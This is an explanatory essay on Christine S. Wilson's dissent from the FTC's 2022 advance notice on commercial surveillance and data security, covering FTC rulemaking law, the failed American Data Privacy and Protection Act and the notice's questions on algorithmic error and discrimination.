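# Christine S. Wilson's dissent from the FTC's 2022 notice on commercial surveillance and data security

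## The 2022 notice, the FTC's rulemaking power and Wilson's vote

On 11 August 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the federal agency for consumer protection and competition, voted 3–2 to publish an advance notice of proposed rulemaking on "commercial surveillance" and data security. An advance notice is a call for public comment issued before an agency drafts a rule. The FTC asked whether it should write national rules on how companies collect, use, share and protect data about people. Until then it had mostly policed these practices one company at a time. Christine S. Wilson, a Republican commissioner from September 2018 to March 2023, voted no and issued a dissent of about three pages. Noah Joshua Phillips, the other Republican, also voted no and dissented separately. Chair Lina M. Khan and Commissioners Rebecca Kelly Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya voted yes, as the FTC reported that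 day.

The United States had no comprehensive federal privacy law, only separate statutes for particular businesses, such as banks and healthcare providers, and for particular kinds of data, such as children's. The Congressional Research Service's *FTC Considers Adopting Commercial Surveillance and Data Security Rules* (2022), a briefing for members of Congress, describes the FTC as filling much of this gap with hundreds of privacy and security cases. The agency brought most of them under one short and very general provision.

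### Section 5

That provision, Section 5 of the FTC Act, bans unfair or deceptive acts or practices in commerce. A practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

The FTC set out a separate test for deception in a 1983 policy statement. A representation, omission or practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably in the circumstances and is material, meaning that it would probably affect what they do or decide about a product.

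In May 2022, for example, the FTC charged Twitter with deception, alleging that it had collected phone numbers and email addresses to make accounts more secure and then let companies use them to target advertisements. The FTC has also brought unfairness cases against companies that applied a revised privacy policy to data they already held, or that failed to take reasonable steps to protect personal information. Section 5 itself doesn't mention any of these practices, give people a right to see or delete their data, or require companies to get consent before collecting it. Most of the cases settle, as the Congressional Research Service noted, so courts have issued relatively few rulings on how Section 5's general wording applies to data.

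The FTC's remedies for a first violation of Section 5 are also fairly weak. The FTC can order a company to stop, or get a court to do so, but it can generally seek a civil penalty only if the company later breaks the order. Refunds for consumers became harder to get in 2021, when the Supreme Court held in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that one much-used section of the Act did not allow them. The remaining route requires the FTC to show that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent.

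The FTC (2025) describes an exception in an overview of its powers. Once it has litigated a case to a final cease-and-desist order, it may seek penalties from other companies that do the same thing knowing it is unlawful. But a settlement is not a litigated order, and most privacy cases end in settlements, so the exception is probably less useful in this field than it seems.

### How the FTC makes a rule under Section 18

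Since 1975, Section 18 of the FTC Act has been the agency's only authority under that Act to make rules against unfair or deceptive practices. These rules, which the FTC calls trade regulation rules, must define the forbidden acts "with specificity" and may include requirements meant to prevent them. The procedure is often called Magnuson-Moss rulemaking, after the 1975 statute that created most of it. It is more laborious than ordinary federal rulemaking, in which an agency publishes a proposal, takes comments and issues a final rule.

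The rulemaking process starts with an advance notice. Under the U.S. Code, the notice must briefly describe the area of inquiry, the FTC's objectives and the regulatory alternatives it is considering, and must invite responses. The FTC also sends the notice to its oversight committees in the House and Senate. The notice imposes no new obligations, and the FTC may end the process there.

To go further, the FTC must publish a notice of proposed rulemaking with the text of the rule, any alternatives and its reasons. It may do this only if it has reason to believe the practices are prevalent. It must send the two committees the proposal 30 days before publication. Interested people can then submit written data, views and arguments, which the FTC must make public.

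The next step may be an informal hearing, run by a presiding officer, where interested people can present their case orally or in writing. If the Commission finds disputed issues of material fact that it needs to resolve, they may also submit rebuttals and cross-examine witnesses. The Commission can limit this by setting time limits, asking the questions itself on a party's behalf, or making rules for parties with similar interests who cannot agree on one representative. There is a verbatim transcript, and the presiding officer recommends a decision. In its public guide to the process, the FTC lists three opportunities for the public to take part: the advance notice, the proposed rule and the hearing, if there is one.

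If the Commission then adopts a final rule, it must publish a statement of basis and purpose with the rule. The statement must cover how prevalent the practices are, in what manner and context they are unfair or deceptive, and the rule's economic effect, including on small businesses and consumers.

Finally, any interested person, including a consumer, has 60 days to challenge the rule in a federal court of appeals. The court must strike down the rule if substantial evidence in the rulemaking record as a whole does not support the Commission's action. It must also do so if the Commission's limits on cross-examination or rebuttal kept out disputed facts needed for a fair decision. The court may not review the adequacy of the statement of basis and purpose, in which the FTC explains the rule.

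Section 18 also restricts rules on advertising to children. The FTC may not make a rule on the ground that such advertising is unfair, either in the proceeding on the subject that it had open in 1980 or in a "substantially similar" one. The 2022 notice included a question about limits on personalized advertising to children. It is not obvious whether a proceeding to set such limits would count as substantially similar.

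According to the Congressional Research Service, the FTC had used this procedure since 1980 to update existing rules, not to create new ones, so a data rule would have been its first wholly new trade regulation rule in decades. In *The FTC's Privacy Rulemaking*, a law firm's note to clients, Hutnik, VanDruff and Burstein (2022) treated the August vote as one of many steps in a long process.

### What a rule would add

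Breaking a trade regulation rule counts as an unfair or deceptive practice unless the rule provides otherwise, so the FTC does not have to prove in each case that the practice meets the Section 5 tests. More important for the majority, the FTC can seek civil penalties for a first violation. To obtain them, it must show that the company knew, or that the circumstances fairly imply it knew, that the act was unfair or deceptive and that the rule prohibited it. A company that did not know still has to compensate consumers for their injury.

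The FTC's notice, *Trade Regulation Rule on Commercial Surveillance and Data Security* (2022), gives four reasons for considering rules, the first of which concerns penalties. The majority reasoned that if a first offence carries no penalty, companies have too little reason to obey the law, and those that spend money on privacy may lose ground to rivals that don't.

The notice also points out that when a hacker has stolen personal data from a badly secured database, an injunction can make the company improve its security but cannot undo the theft. A rule cannot undo it either, but it adds the threat of a penalty beforehand and a better chance of compensation afterwards.

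Another reason is that some misuse of data causes no direct financial loss, or none that anyone can measure in a single case, so refunds are a poor remedy. The majority thought this problem was especially pronounced with automated decision-making systems, which are software that makes or informs decisions about people. Civil penalties avoid part of the problem because they are based on violations rather than measured losses. Compensation under a rule would still be difficult for much the same reason.

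The fourth reason was that the FTC had too little staff and money to investigate every reported practice. A rule would still have to be enforced, but it could clarify legal obligations for whole industries in a way that single cases could not.

### What the notice asked

The notice defines "commercial surveillance" very broadly, as the collection, aggregation, analysis, retention, transfer or monetization of consumer data and of information companies derive directly from it. The definition covers data that people knowingly provide, for instance when they buy something, as well as data that companies gather while people browse or open an app. A shop that keeps a customer's delivery address therefore engages in commercial surveillance. The FTC's press release described the term more narrowly, as the business of collecting, analysing and profiting from information about people. The broad definition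 does not by itself mean that the majority thought all such conduct unlawful, because the notice repeatedly refers to "harmful" commercial surveillance.

The notice also defines "consumer" broadly, to include workers and businesses as well as people who buy retail goods and services. The FTC had precedents for this, including actions over companies' failure to protect employees' data and a $61.7 million settlement with Amazon in 2021 over tips withheld from delivery drivers. A federal district court had also accepted in 2008 that businesses can be consumers under the Act.

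The notice centers on a list of 95 questions. The first three groups cover harms, children and costs, and the last 66 questions cover whether and how to regulate.

| Subject | Questions | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Harm to consumers | 1–12 | Which practices are prevalent; which harms people cannot easily notice or measure |
| Children and teenagers | 13–23 | A right for teenagers to erase data; limits on personalized advertising whatever parents consent to |
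| Costs and benefits | 24–29 | Effects on innovation and competition; the cost of making no rule |
| Rulemaking in general | 30 | Whether to use Section 18 at all; whether self-regulation works |
| Data security | 31–36 | Encryption; certified security standards |
| Collection, use, retention and transfer | 37–52 | Facial recognition; limiting data to what a service needs |
| Automated decision-making systems | 53–64 | How common errors are and how to measure them |
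| Discrimination based on protected categories | 65–72 | Whether rules should cover every sector |
| Consumer consent | 73–82 | Whether to ban some practices even when people agree to them |
| Notice, transparency and disclosure | 83–93 | Outside audits; plain-language explanations |
| Remedies | 94 | Forbidding companies to profit from unlawful uses of automated systems |
| Obsolescence | 95 | How rules should cope with changing business models |

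The notice contains no draft rule. In it, the FTC described itself as "beginning to consider the potential need for rules", and a footnote said it was wary of committing to any approach, even preliminarily, before hearing from the public. This was slightly at odds with Section 18, which requires an advance notice to name the alternatives under consideration. The FTC answered that its questions already touched on several, such as restrictions on certain practices and duties of disclosure. It added that the public's comments would be useful for its enforcement work, and perhaps for Congress, even if no rule followed.

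The FTC invited comment on all potential rules, including those already in force abroad and in individual states, and said that a later proposal could go beyond the notice. It also asked about harm to competition. Section 18 does not cover rules against unfair methods of competition, so the FTC noted that it could propose those without an advance notice. The comment period ran for 60 days from the notice's publication in the Federal Register on 22 August, and the FTC held an online public forum on 8 September.

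### The layout of the dissent

Wilson was already familiar with the majority's concerns. Three of the notice's footnotes cite her speeches and testimony, including one that supports the point that people cannot evaluate a service without meaningful access to information about what it does with their data.

Her dissent opens with a case for federal privacy legislation. She then gives her main reason for voting no, which is that opponents of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act (ADPPA), a bipartisan bill then before Congress, might use the notice as an excuse to derail it. Four further misgivings follow:

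- the changes that the FTC had made in July 2021 to its own procedures for Section 18 rulemaking;
- the reach of the notice into practices for which, in her view, the FTC lacked clear evidence of a widespread pattern;
- the likelihood that courts would reject an overreaching rule;
- her lack of confidence that Khan would keep any proposal within the powers Congress had given the agency.

After these comes a passage on children, in which she welcomes separate legislation to protect them online.

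## Why Wilson wanted Congress to set the rules

In February 2022, six months before the vote, Wilson told an interviewer from the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that she opposed more regulation both personally and professionally because it can stifle competition. But she made an exception for a national privacy law. According to Bryan, Fath and Soltys (2022), in *Early FTC Action in 2022 on Data Privacy, Facial Recognition and AI*, she said that most markets work best when supply and demand drive them, but that the market for personal data can't work that way.

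### The market for personal data

Wilson sees consumers' lack of information as part of the problem. In the interview, she described consumers as sellers of personal data who typically don't know how companies collect or use it, so they can't decide when to part with it. She makes the same point in her dissent and argues that a federal law would show people what data companies collect and how they use, share and sell it.

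She also argued that the use of data creates externalities, which are costs or benefits that fall on people outside a transaction. For example, when someone lets an app copy their phone's contact list, the user gets a convenience and the company gets the data, but the friends on the list bear some of the risk of a leak without being asked. A company that doesn't bear the full cost of a leak will probably spend too little on preventing one.

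Better information would not solve this second problem, because a fully informed user might still hand over their friends' numbers. If Wilson was right about externalities, the law needs to limit what companies do with data as well as make them disclose their practices.

The majority largely shared this diagnosis. Slaughter wrote that the existing approach, in which companies publish privacy policies and users consent to them, had failed. She cited a 2021 FTC staff study of internet providers, which found that companies buried important disclosures in endless terms and offered choices that were often illusory. So the market-failure argument is a reason to regulate, but it doesn't settle whether Congress or the FTC should do it.

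Wilson's other arguments are stronger reasons to prefer Congress. She wanted businesses to have one clear set of rules instead of a growing patchwork of state laws. By August 2022, California, Colorado, Connecticut, Utah and Virginia had enacted comprehensive privacy laws. Congress can expressly override such laws, while an FTC rule would probably displace only those that conflicted with it.

She also thought new technology was opening gaps between the federal laws for particular sectors. The main health privacy law, for example, covers doctors and insurers but not most fitness apps. An FTC rule could fill some of these gaps, but the FTC Act exempts banks and common carriers, such as telephone companies.

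Wilson also wrote that a national law would help curb violations of civil liberties, and suggested that this might be its most important benefit. The effect would be indirect, since a consumer privacy law mainly restricts companies. But officials can buy or demand the data companies hold, so limiting what companies collect also limits what officials can get.

### An FTC rule as second best

Wilson was asking Congress for a privacy law by May 2019, when she testified before a House subcommittee. She wrote in her dissent that the events of 2020 deepened her concerns and that, as Congress still did nothing, she became willing to consider an FTC rule.

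In February 2021, Wilson publicly signaled that she was open to an FTC privacy rule. She hoped that Congress would act, but added that "if Congress doesn't act, maybe we do spend that time". The privacy blogger who writes as Dissent (2021) reposted an account of her remarks in *FTC Commissioner Wilson Signals Openness to Data Privacy Rulemaking*. The account came from the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group that wanted such a rule. According to Wilson's 2022 dissent, she stressed even then that an FTC rule would be "vastly inferior" to legislation.

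A year later, in the Chamber of Commerce interview, she again preferred a statute and wanted more money for the agencies that would enforce it. She opposed creating a new privacy bureau. She also opposed regulating artificial intelligence and facial recognition because she thought they needed room to develop while the FTC policed abuses under Section 5.

Her vote in August 2022 is consistent with what she had said in 2021. She was open to a rule only if Congress failed to act, and Congress was now considering a serious bill. The weakness of this position is that she had set no deadline, and Congress can consider privacy bills for years without passing one.

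There are good reasons to think an FTC rule would be inferior to legislation. It could cover only prevalent practices that are unfair or deceptive, and it could not expand the agency's jurisdiction or funding. Jessica Rich (2023), a former director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, told a House subcommittee that only Congress could establish protections as broad as those in the ADPPA. A rule might also be less stable. ITIF's *FTC Announcement on “Commercial Surveillance” Highlights the Need for Federal Data Privacy* (2022), a commentary from a technology policy think tank, warned that rules adopted on party-line votes could change whenever control of the agency did.

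Wilson's case for voting no in August 2022 depended on the ADPPA having a real chance of passing. She had not claimed that an FTC rule would be worse than no rule, and the points above don't imply that it would be.

### The ADPPA in August 2022

The ADPPA would have regulated data across most of the economy, including nonprofits and common carriers. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the American Data Privacy and Protection Act, H.R. 8152* (2022), the bill would have let companies collect, use or transfer personal data only as far as reasonably necessary and proportionate to provide a service the person had requested, or for one of 17 other permitted purposes. Companies would also have needed express consent, with some exceptions, before passing sensitive data to anyone else.

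The bill would have let people see, correct and delete the data that a company held about them, and refuse targeted advertising. It would have banned companies from targeting advertising at anyone they knew to be under 17. Data brokers above a certain size would have had to join a public register, through which people could tell all of them at once to stop collecting their data. The bill would also have set security requirements, banned discriminatory uses of data and required assessments of large companies' algorithms.

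These provisions would have addressed both market failures Wilson described. The disclosure requirements and individual rights would have given consumers more information and control, and the limits on collection would have reduced the risks to people outside the transaction.

The bill also offered a compromise on whether federal law should override state privacy laws and whether individuals should be able to sue, two questions that had blocked earlier bills. A bill by Senator Maria Cantwell, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, would have let people sue and kept more protective state laws. A draft by House Republicans would have overridden state laws and barred private lawsuits.

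The ADPPA would have let people sue in federal court starting two years after enactment. It would also have overridden most state privacy laws, while preserving 16 categories of them. Wilson supported the bill even though she had argued against private lawsuits in February, saying that class actions cost businesses a great deal and do little for consumers.

On 20 July 2022 the House Committee on Energy and Commerce approved the bill by 53 votes to 2, with three members not voting. The committee's *Roll Call Vote #137* (2022) lists 29 Democrats and 24 Republicans in favor. The two members who voted against it, Anna Eshoo and Nanette Barragán, were both California Democrats. When the FTC published its notice three weeks later, the bill was waiting for a vote of the full House, and lawmakers were away until 6 September.

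### The derailment argument

Wilson's main reason for voting no, the risk that the notice would become an "excuse to derail" the bill, depends on three premises:

1. Opponents of the ADPPA would cite the notice as a reason not to pass it.
2. This could defeat a bill that Congress might otherwise have passed.
3. The loss of the bill would do more harm than an early start on a rule would do good.

She made the point more sharply in remarks quoted by the IAPP (2022), an association of privacy professionals, saying it would be "tragic" if Khan's FTC derailed what the agency had long sought. Phillips was milder and wrote only that he hoped the process would not upset Congress's work.

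In response to Wilson, Bedoya said he hoped the ADPPA would pass soon and promised that, if it did, he would not vote for any rule that overlapped with it. He concluded that there were "no grounds" for using the FTC's process as a reason to delay the bill.

This promise mattered more than one commissioner's promise usually would, because the majority could not adopt an overlapping rule without his vote if both Republicans continued to vote no. According to Rich, Khan and Slaughter had also stated or implied that they would back away from the rulemaking if Congress passed a comprehensive law. The risk that companies would face two competing sets of federal rules was therefore a fairly weak argument against the bill.

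But Bedoya's promise applied only once the bill had become law, and it couldn't stop members of Congress from using the notice as the excuse Wilson had predicted, even if it left them without good grounds for doing so. A member who preferred an FTC rule to the ADPPA, or who wanted to see what the agency would do first, could still have cited the notice as a reason to wait.

Slaughter wrote that the best time to start was years ago and the second-best time was now. She said she would prefer legislation, but knew from experience how often bills fail and didn't want the agency to "press pause indefinitely." She also didn't think the notice would make Congress less ambitious. She expected the public comments to help Congress if the bill stalled, and to help the FTC if a new law required it to write rules. She cited a September 2021 letter in which nine senators, most of whom had sponsored privacy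 bills, described the efforts in Congress and at the FTC as parallel and encouraged the FTC to use all its tools.

For Slaughter, the "worst outcome" was that the FTC would never start work on rules and Congress would never pass a law, rather than that the FTC would start and Congress would then pass one. This is a strong argument for starting if the notice has no effect on Congress, because an early start uses some staff time if the bill passes and saves time if it fails. Wilson objected that the notice could itself make the bill less likely to pass, in which case starting early might do far more harm than wasting staff time.

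Slaughter's argument is also stronger against an indefinite delay than against a short one. The sitting Congress ended on 3 January 2023, so the FTC could have waited to see what happened to the ADPPA and lost less than five months, a short time in a process that Slaughter called "laborious and time-consuming". Not waiting risked a larger loss if it hurt the bill's chances. 48 public interest groups warned Speaker Nancy Pelosi in a letter on 25 August that a failure to act could hold up progress on privacy for years.

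Wilson had a good case that the bill was worth more than a few months' head start, but it is much less clear that the notice put the bill at risk.

### What stopped the bill

The ADPPA was in trouble well before 11 August. In June, Cantwell said it had "major enforcement holes" and was too weak to justify overriding state laws. The Spokesman-Review's *Sen. Cantwell casts doubt on prospect of major data privacy bill* also quoted her as saying that Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, had ruled out bringing it up in the Senate. But according to Communications Daily (2022), Schumer's office said he supported a privacy bill that "all four corners" agreed to, meaning the senior Democrat and Republican on each chamber's commerce committee. Cantwell was one of the four, so this condition effectively gave her a veto.

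On the day of the notice, a Politico article that the advocacy group Tech Oversight (2022) reposted described privacy legislation as "stuck in limbo".

The other obstacle was opposition from California, whose governor and privacy agency objected that the bill would replace the state's law with something weaker. Ashkan Soltani, the head of the agency, said Californians could lose the ability to opt out of automated profiling, for example. California's attorney general and nine others complained that the bill would set a maximum level of privacy rights when it should set a minimum.

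Eshoo had proposed an amendment in committee that would have let states pass stronger laws. Frank Pallone, the committee's Democratic chair and the bill's author, opposed the amendment because it would undo the bill's compromises and could lose Republican votes. The Los Angeles Times' *Congress mulls data privacy bill that would void California’s tougher protections* (2022) describes this dispute. It also reports a concern, after the Supreme Court overruled *Roe v. Wade*, that police could use the bill's law enforcement exception to obtain data about abortions.

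Pelosi, who also represented California, announced on 1 September that she opposed the bill in its existing form. According to Axios' *Pelosi rejects bipartisan privacy bill* (2022), she argued that California's protections must survive and that states must be free to respond to new technology. The IAPP's *Pelosi opposes proposed American Data Privacy and Protection Act* reported that she would not hold a vote on the bill as it stood. Brookings' *Will California be the death of national privacy legislation* attributes her position to lobbying by California officials.

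The bill never reached the House floor. LegiScan's *American Data Privacy and Protection Act* (2022) shows that the committee formally reported it on 30 December 2022 and that it went onto the House calendar the same day. The bill expired when that Congress ended four days later.

There is little sign that the FTC's notice contributed. Cantwell objected seven weeks before the notice. Pelosi objected three weeks after it, but her objections concerned California law, and neither Axios nor the Los Angeles Times reported that she mentioned the FTC.

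Several critics of the notice used it to argue for legislation. ITIF called it a distraction at best, but also another "wake-up call" for Congress to pass a privacy law. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, said in her office's *Blackburn Statement On FTC Privacy Proceeding* (2022) that the agency should have waited for Congress and that she would welcome a federal law. Pallone appreciated the notice but said Congress still had a responsibility to act.

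Cameron Kerry (2022), in *The FTC Ups the Ante for Federal Privacy Legislation*, likewise saw the rulemaking as an incentive to pass the ADPPA. This makes sense for businesses and Republicans who distrusted Khan, since the notice gave them a new reason to prefer a law they had helped negotiate.

The notice could, however, have made it easier for the bill's Democratic critics to let it fail, because an FTC rule offered some prospect of national protection without the ADPPA's broad override of California law. This is probably the most plausible version of Wilson's concern, and the critics might not have said so publicly. But they already had strong reasons to oppose the bill, so the notice seems unlikely to have been decisive.

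### Later bills

In April 2024 Cantwell and Cathy McMorris Rodgers, the Republican who by then chaired the House committee, released a draft successor, the American Privacy Rights Act. According to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science and Transportation's *Committee Chairs Cantwell, McMorris Rodgers Unveil Historic Draft Comprehensive Data Privacy Legislation*, the draft would have replaced comprehensive state privacy laws with a national standard. Cantwell was now a sponsor, but California objected again.

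The IAPP's *A window into proposed APRA from lead US Senate drafter* notes that the draft bill included a clause ending the FTC's rulemaking on commercial surveillance, on which the agency had announced nothing new since the comment period closed in November 2022. The clause somewhat weakens the argument that the rulemaking could derail privacy legislation, because it shows how easily Congress could have dealt with any overlap.

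The House committee scheduled a session on the new bill for 27 June 2024 and cancelled it at the last minute. In February 2025, two and a half years after Wilson's vote, the committee's new Republican leaders, Brett Guthrie and John Joyce, set up a working group on comprehensive privacy legislation, which asked for public responses by 7 April. The Free State Foundation (2025), a think tank, called the working group the first notable federal step since the cancelled session.

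### Children's privacy and enforcement cases

Wilson wanted Congress to protect children online as well as pass a general privacy law. Her dissent welcomes two bills, the Kids Online Safety Act and the Children and Teens' Online Privacy Protection Act. Existing federal law on children's privacy covers only those under 13. She cited research on how platforms track children and sometimes steer them towards harmful content, and on rising anxiety and depression among teenagers, particularly girls who spend a lot of time on social media. Bedoya shared her concern but noted that the research was still developing and cited a paper that criticized some of it.

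Although Wilson voted against the notice, she supported FTC action on privacy against individual companies. In *Prepared Remarks of Commissioner Alvaro M. Bedoya* (2023), Bedoya recalled that she had voted with the majority on Kochava and Fortnite, and that her input had improved cases like these. The FTC sued Kochava, a data broker, in August 2022 for selling location data from people's phones. In December 2022 Epic Games, which makes Fortnite, agreed to pay more than half a billion dollars over alleged privacy violations and unwanted charges.

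The Epic and Kochava cases show why both Wilson and the majority wanted something more than Section 5. The Epic settlement included a $275 million penalty, which the FTC could seek because Congress had passed a specific law on children's privacy. The FTC had only Section 5 to use against Kochava, so it could not seek a penalty.

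## Whether the notice reached beyond the evidence, including on automated decisions

Wilson also objected to the scope of the notice. She thought the majority had presented many practices as clearly unfair or deceptive even though they were far outside the FTC's enforcement experience. She argued that the agency had no clear evidence of a widespread pattern for many of these practices.

This objection is partly about whether the practices break the law and partly about how common they are. Both matter because, under Section 18, the FTC can propose a rule against a practice only if it is both unlawful and common.

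### The prevalence condition

Before it proposes a rule, the FTC must have "reason to believe" that the unfair or deceptive practices it would cover are prevalent. In the notice, the FTC set out the two ways it can meet this condition:

- it has already issued cease-and-desist orders about such practices; or
- any other information "indicates a widespread pattern of unfair or deceptive acts or practices".

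This test is not very demanding. The statute sets no minimum number of orders and no minimum share of companies for a practice to count as widespread. It also doesn't exclude orders that companies accepted in settlements, so the FTC can count the consent orders that make up much of its privacy record. "Any other information" could include academic research, consumer complaints or press reports.

Wilson seems to have wanted more than the statute requires, since she looked for clear evidence and the standard is only reason to believe. But the pattern does have to be one of unlawful conduct. Millions of companies keep customer records, for example, but that is no reason to think the practice is unfair.

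### Data security and algorithmic error

Wilson's objection is weak when applied to rules on data security. The FTC had filed complaints against the hotel group Wyndham in 2012 and the credit bureau Equifax in 2019 for failing to take reasonable measures to protect personal information. In June 2022 it accused the former operator of CafePress, a merchandise website, of failing to protect Social Security numbers and answers to password-reset questions, and of covering up a breach. Other cases concerned false claims about security. The FTC's orders against Zoom and Uber, among others, required privacy or security programs and regular outside assessments.

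In Question 33 of the notice, the FTC asked whether it should write the existing ban on deceptive security claims into a rule, so that it could seek penalties for a first violation. Such a rule seems to fall within the agency's experience.

Question 53 of the notice begins "How prevalent is algorithmic error?", and in question 54 the FTC asks for the best ways to measure it. Since the FTC was still asking how to measure algorithmic error, it probably didn't have much evidence of how widespread the problem was.

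Few of the cases cited in the notice came close to the subject of automated decisions. In 2020 the FTC sued AppFolio over inaccurate tenant screening, but it could rely on the Fair Credit Reporting Act, in which Congress had set a standard of accuracy. In 2021 it made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete work product derived from people's data. That case concerned how the company had obtained and used the data, not whether its software made mistakes.

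Figures on error rates wouldn't be enough to justify a rule either. Suppose a screening program wrongly rejects 4 in every 100 good tenants, and staff doing the same job by hand wrongly reject 7. The program's mistakes could cause substantial injury that applicants can't avoid, but banning it would lead to more mistakes. Under the unfairness test, the FTC would have to weigh the injury against the program's benefits. Question 59 asks whether the alternatives to automated systems would be less prone to error.

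The FTC could avoid some of this difficulty by copying its approach to data security, where the unfair practice is failing to take reasonable precautions rather than the breach itself. A rule could require companies to test their systems and fix errors that are cheap to fix. The FTC would need evidence that many companies fail to do this. The notice doesn't provide that evidence, though such a failure is easier to define than a general rate of algorithmic error.

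### The questions on automated decisions and discrimination

Wilson's dissent does not mention algorithms, artificial intelligence or discrimination, so applying her objection to the notice's 20 questions about them is an inference. The questions are still a good test of her objection because the FTC had much less experience with these subjects than with data security.

Questions 53 to 64 cover automated decision-making systems. The FTC asked how common errors are, whether companies rely too heavily on these systems' outputs, and whether they could reduce errors without new rules. In Question 56, it asked whether to make companies certify that their systems meet standards of accuracy, validity or reliability. The standards might come from the FTC or an outside body, or companies might only have to certify that they follow their own published policies.

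In Question 57, the FTC asked who benefits from automated decisions, who loses, and how far such practices violate Section 5. In Question 60, it asked whether rules should forbid or limit developing, designing and using systems that produce outcomes violating Section 5, and whether those rules should apply to the whole economy. It also asked how restrictions would affect prices and access to products. The last three questions concern legal obstacles, including the First Amendment and Section 230, which protects online platforms from liability for what their users post.

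Questions 65 to 72 are about discrimination. Some are factual, such as how prevalent algorithmic discrimination is and how to measure it. Three others are broader questions about the FTC's role.

In Question 67, the FTC asked whether it should bar or limit automated systems because their results are discriminatory, regardless of the data or methods that produced them. For instance, a lender might never use an applicant's race but use education in a way that disadvantages graduates of historically Black colleges. Under a rule based on outcomes, the lender could be liable even if it did not intend to discriminate. The FTC also asked which standards it should use to judge unequal outcomes and how to treat discrimination that involves more than one protected category.

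In Question 69, the FTC asks whether it should write rules for areas where Congress has already legislated, such as housing, employment and consumer finance. Overlapping rules could give companies two different standards for the same decision. Excluding these areas would avoid that, but the rules would not cover some of the decisions that affect people most.

In Question 71, the FTC asks how far it may use its unfairness authority to write antidiscrimination rules, and whether it should. Khan (2022), in *FTC Chair Lina Khan Speaks on Data Security Rulemaking*, also presented this as an open question. She said that automated systems sometimes discriminate, "including in contexts where this discrimination is unlawful". This implies that existing law doesn't forbid it in other contexts, where a new rule would matter most and the FTC's authority is most open to challenge.

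### How strong the FTC's evidence was

Wilson's claim that the majority presented practices as clearly unlawful is only partly right on these subjects. The FTC often hedged, writing that harmful surveillance and poor data security "may be prevalent" and that some hiring systems had "reportedly" learned to prefer men. But it also stated flatly that companies' growing reliance on automated systems "is creating new forms and mechanisms for discrimination".

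The evidence for that statement was varied but weak as proof of a commercial pattern. The FTC cited research on face recognition software that misidentified dark-skinned women more often than light-skinned men, and on music services that were more likely to recommend male artists. Its other examples included delays in child welfare services and gunshot detectors that sent police to majority-minority neighborhoods when people lit fireworks. These last two mainly concern public services, so they reveal little about how companies treat consumers. The hiring example came from a report on a recruiting tool that Amazon had scrapped.

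The notice's strongest example was a June 2022 Justice Department settlement with Meta over a system for delivering housing advertisements. The case was the department's first challenge to algorithmic discrimination under the Fair Housing Act. It showed that such discrimination was real and that a civil rights law could already address some of it.

Together, these examples justified asking questions. They probably would not have supported a proposed rule for the whole economy, because they come from very different settings and mostly don't show how often consumers suffer substantial injury. A narrower rule, such as one on advertisements for housing or credit, would have needed less evidence.

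### What the ADPPA would have done

Wilson endorsed a bill, the ADPPA, that would itself have regulated algorithms and discrimination. Section 207 of the version that the House committee reported, U.S. Congress' *HR 8152* (2022), covers both. It would have barred companies from collecting, processing or transferring data in a way that discriminated in goods or services on the basis of race, color, religion, national origin, sex or disability, with exceptions for companies testing themselves for unlawful discrimination, for efforts to diversify a pool of applicants or customers, and for private clubs.

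This ban might have covered unintended discrimination too. It applied to uses of data that discriminate in goods or services or "otherwise" make their equal enjoyment unavailable. The Fair Housing Act has similar wording, which the Supreme Court relied on in 2015 when it held that people can sue over a policy's unequal effects without proving intent. Courts might have read the ADPPA the same way, and its ban would then have come close to what the FTC asked about in question 67.

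The bill would also have required the largest data holders to assess any algorithm that posed a consequential risk of harm, first within two years of enactment and then every year. Each assessment had to describe the algorithm's design, purpose, data and outputs, judge whether it was necessary and proportionate, and set out steps to reduce possible harms. The listed harms included disparate impact by race, sex or political party registration.

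Companies of any size that knowingly developed algorithms for consequential decisions would have had to evaluate each algorithm's design and training data before using it. They would have had to send their assessments to the FTC within 30 days, but Congress left most of the results out of public view by letting companies choose whether to publish a summary.

Section 207 was narrower than the notice in some ways. It set no maximum error rate and didn't include age, which the FTC had mentioned in question 65. Its ban concerned goods and services, so it didn't plainly cover hiring, although the assessments had to address access to employment. It also let the FTC write rules only on how large data holders submit their assessments and how they may exclude low-risk algorithms.

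Wilson's support for the bill makes it hard to read her dissent as opposition to all regulation of algorithms. She may not have liked section 207, though, since she backed the bill despite her earlier opposition to private lawsuits and to regulating artificial intelligence. She may have accepted the section as part of a compromise, or thought it acceptable for Congress to make these decisions. Unlike the FTC, Congress doesn't have to show that a practice is prevalent before banning it.

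### Wilson's view of discrimination as an unfair practice

Two months after the notice, Wilson indicated much more clearly how she would have answered question 71. On 18 October 2022 the FTC announced a settlement with Passport Automotive Group, which ran nine car dealerships. Passport let employees, rather than an algorithm, decide whether to reduce a standard 2% markup on car loans, but didn't enforce its rules on when they could do so. The FTC alleged that Black customers paid on average $291 more in interest than similarly situated non-Latino White customers, and Latino customers $235 more.

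The FTC charged Passport under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which bans discrimination in lending, and also alleged that the higher costs were unfair under Section 5. Phillips (2022) wrote in *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Noah Joshua Phillips* that this was the first time the agency had called the disparate impact of a business's conduct unfair. He supported the lending charge but dissented from the unfairness charge.

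*Update on Discrimination and Unfairness*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, reports that Wilson agreed with Phillips on the merits, though she labeled her vote a partial concurrence and partial dissent. Another law firm, Seyfarth, also reports that she joined his dissent. In most of her own statement, she argued instead that the FTC had too little evidence to hold two Passport executives personally liable.

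Phillips argued that when Congress wants to ban discrimination, it says so and names the protected groups and the settings covered. The Age Discrimination in Employment Act, for example, protects workers aged 40 and over. Section 5 does none of this, so he thought the majority's theory could make almost any disparity unlawful, including one based on customer loyalty. His example was a music service that recommends more male artists than female artists, and he cited a study the majority had cited in the notice as evidence of a problem.

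He also thought the theory could forbid what civil rights law allows. In a disparate impact case under the Fair Housing Act, the plaintiff must first show that a neutral policy has an unequal effect. If the defendant then shows a legitimate need for the policy, it wins unless there is a less discriminatory way to meet that need. Under the unfairness test, the FTC could forbid the same policy because it thought the harm exceeded the benefits, even if no less discriminatory alternative existed.

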